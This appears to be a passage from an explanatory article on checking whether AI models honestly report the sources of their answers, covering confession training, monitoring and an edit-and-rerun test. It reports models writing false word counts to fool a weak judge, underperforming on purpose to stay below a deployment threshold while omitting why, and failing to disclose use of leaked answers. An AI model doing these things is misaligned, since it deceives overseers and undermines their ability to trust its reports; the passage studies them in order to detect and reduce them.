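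In an experiment that supports this argument, OpenAI trained a model on writing tasks that required exact word counts, using a judge that was bad at counting. The model learned to write false word counts after its sentences, and the judge missed more and more of the violations. The same judge scored the confessions, yet the model eventually admitted nearly all of its violations.

Averaged over several tests, a version of GPT-5 trained this way broke its instructions without confessing in 4.4% of all cases. The share of violations it concealed depends on how often it broke its instructions, and would be about 9% if it did so half the time and 44% if it did so a tenth of the time. The average also combines hallucinations with scheming, hacking and ignored instructions, so it doesn't measure honesty about invented evidence.

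Confessions fail mostly when the model doesn't realize that it made a mistake, and prior-only answers may often be mistakes of this kind. A model that has confidently described a broken rib may have nothing to indicate that it guessed, so if asked whether it examined the film as instructed, it may sincerely answer yes. The confession judge is unlikely to correct it, because the judge has no record of what the model did. The judge rewards accounts backed by evidence, and a detailed description of the film could look like good evidence.

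Barak and colleagues report a related weakness. They tested whether a monitor could detect that a hint or a bias had influenced an answer, given either the model's confession or its written reasoning. This is close to asking what the answer rests on. In many cases the confession was less useful than the reasoning, which didn't surprise them because they designed confessions to reveal wrongdoing rather than influence. In another test, the model admitted submitting wrong answers but often left out that it did so to keep its score below a threshold for deployment.

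Still, the model may have an advantage over an outside reader, because when it writes a confession it can draw on the internal activity that produced the answer. Brink and colleagues' probes suggest that this activity contains information about the source. Barak and colleagues haven't yet measured how much this access helps.

The wording of the request matters too. Anthropic tested whether Claude models would disclose that they had seen leaked answers while solving a problem. The models admitted it in the vast majority of cases when a follow-up message asked specifically. They were less likely to mention using the leak in their explanations if the instructions had called it cheating. Mythos 5 failed to report leaks in about a quarter of cases even when the instructions told it to. A developer who wants to know whether an answer came from the X-ray should therefore ask specifically about that,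 in neutral terms.

### Checking the statement against a changed input

A developer can check a model's statement about where its answer came from by recording the statement, changing the evidence, and asking the original question again in a new conversation. Each kind of statement leads to a different prediction about the new answer.

| Statement with the first answer | Change | Expected second answer |
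|---|---|---|
| "Clause 2 gives two months." | Clause 2 now gives five months | "Five months" |
| "I know from elsewhere that the capital is Berlin." | The document now names Munich | "Berlin", perhaps with a note about the conflict |
| "I can't tell, because the page is missing." | The page is restored | An answer based on the page |

Suppose a model answers 200 questions, crediting the supplied document for 150 answers and general knowledge for the other 50. After the document is edited, 120 of the 150 answers follow the edit, as do 5 of the 50. A model that always credited the document would be right for those 125 answers, or 62.5% of the time, although its statements would carry no information. It is therefore better to measure accuracy separately for answers that followed the edit and answers that didn't. The model in this example correctly credited the document for 120 of the 125 answers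 that followed the edit (96%) and general knowledge for 45 of the 75 that didn't (60%). The other 30 are the apparent false claims of evidence.

Some of those 30 claims may be true, because a model that used the original document may still reject or miss the edit. When the model's memory and the document agree, it may be most accurate to say that the model relied on both, which a single edit can't fully test.

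The same comparison could provide the record that the confession judge lacks. A developer would reward the statement when it matches the result of the changed run, and leave the reward for the answer unchanged. The model wouldn't need an existing ability to detect its own guesses, because training could teach it which of its internal states go with answers that stay the same after an edit. Zhou and colleagues trained a model to report on itself using labels of this kind, which suggests that this is possible.

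Once trained, the model could report its source without a second run. The developer would still need to repeat the test on a sample of new answers, since further training can change how the model uses evidence. The developer also shouldn't lower an answer's reward because the model reported guessing, since that could train the model to stop reporting it.
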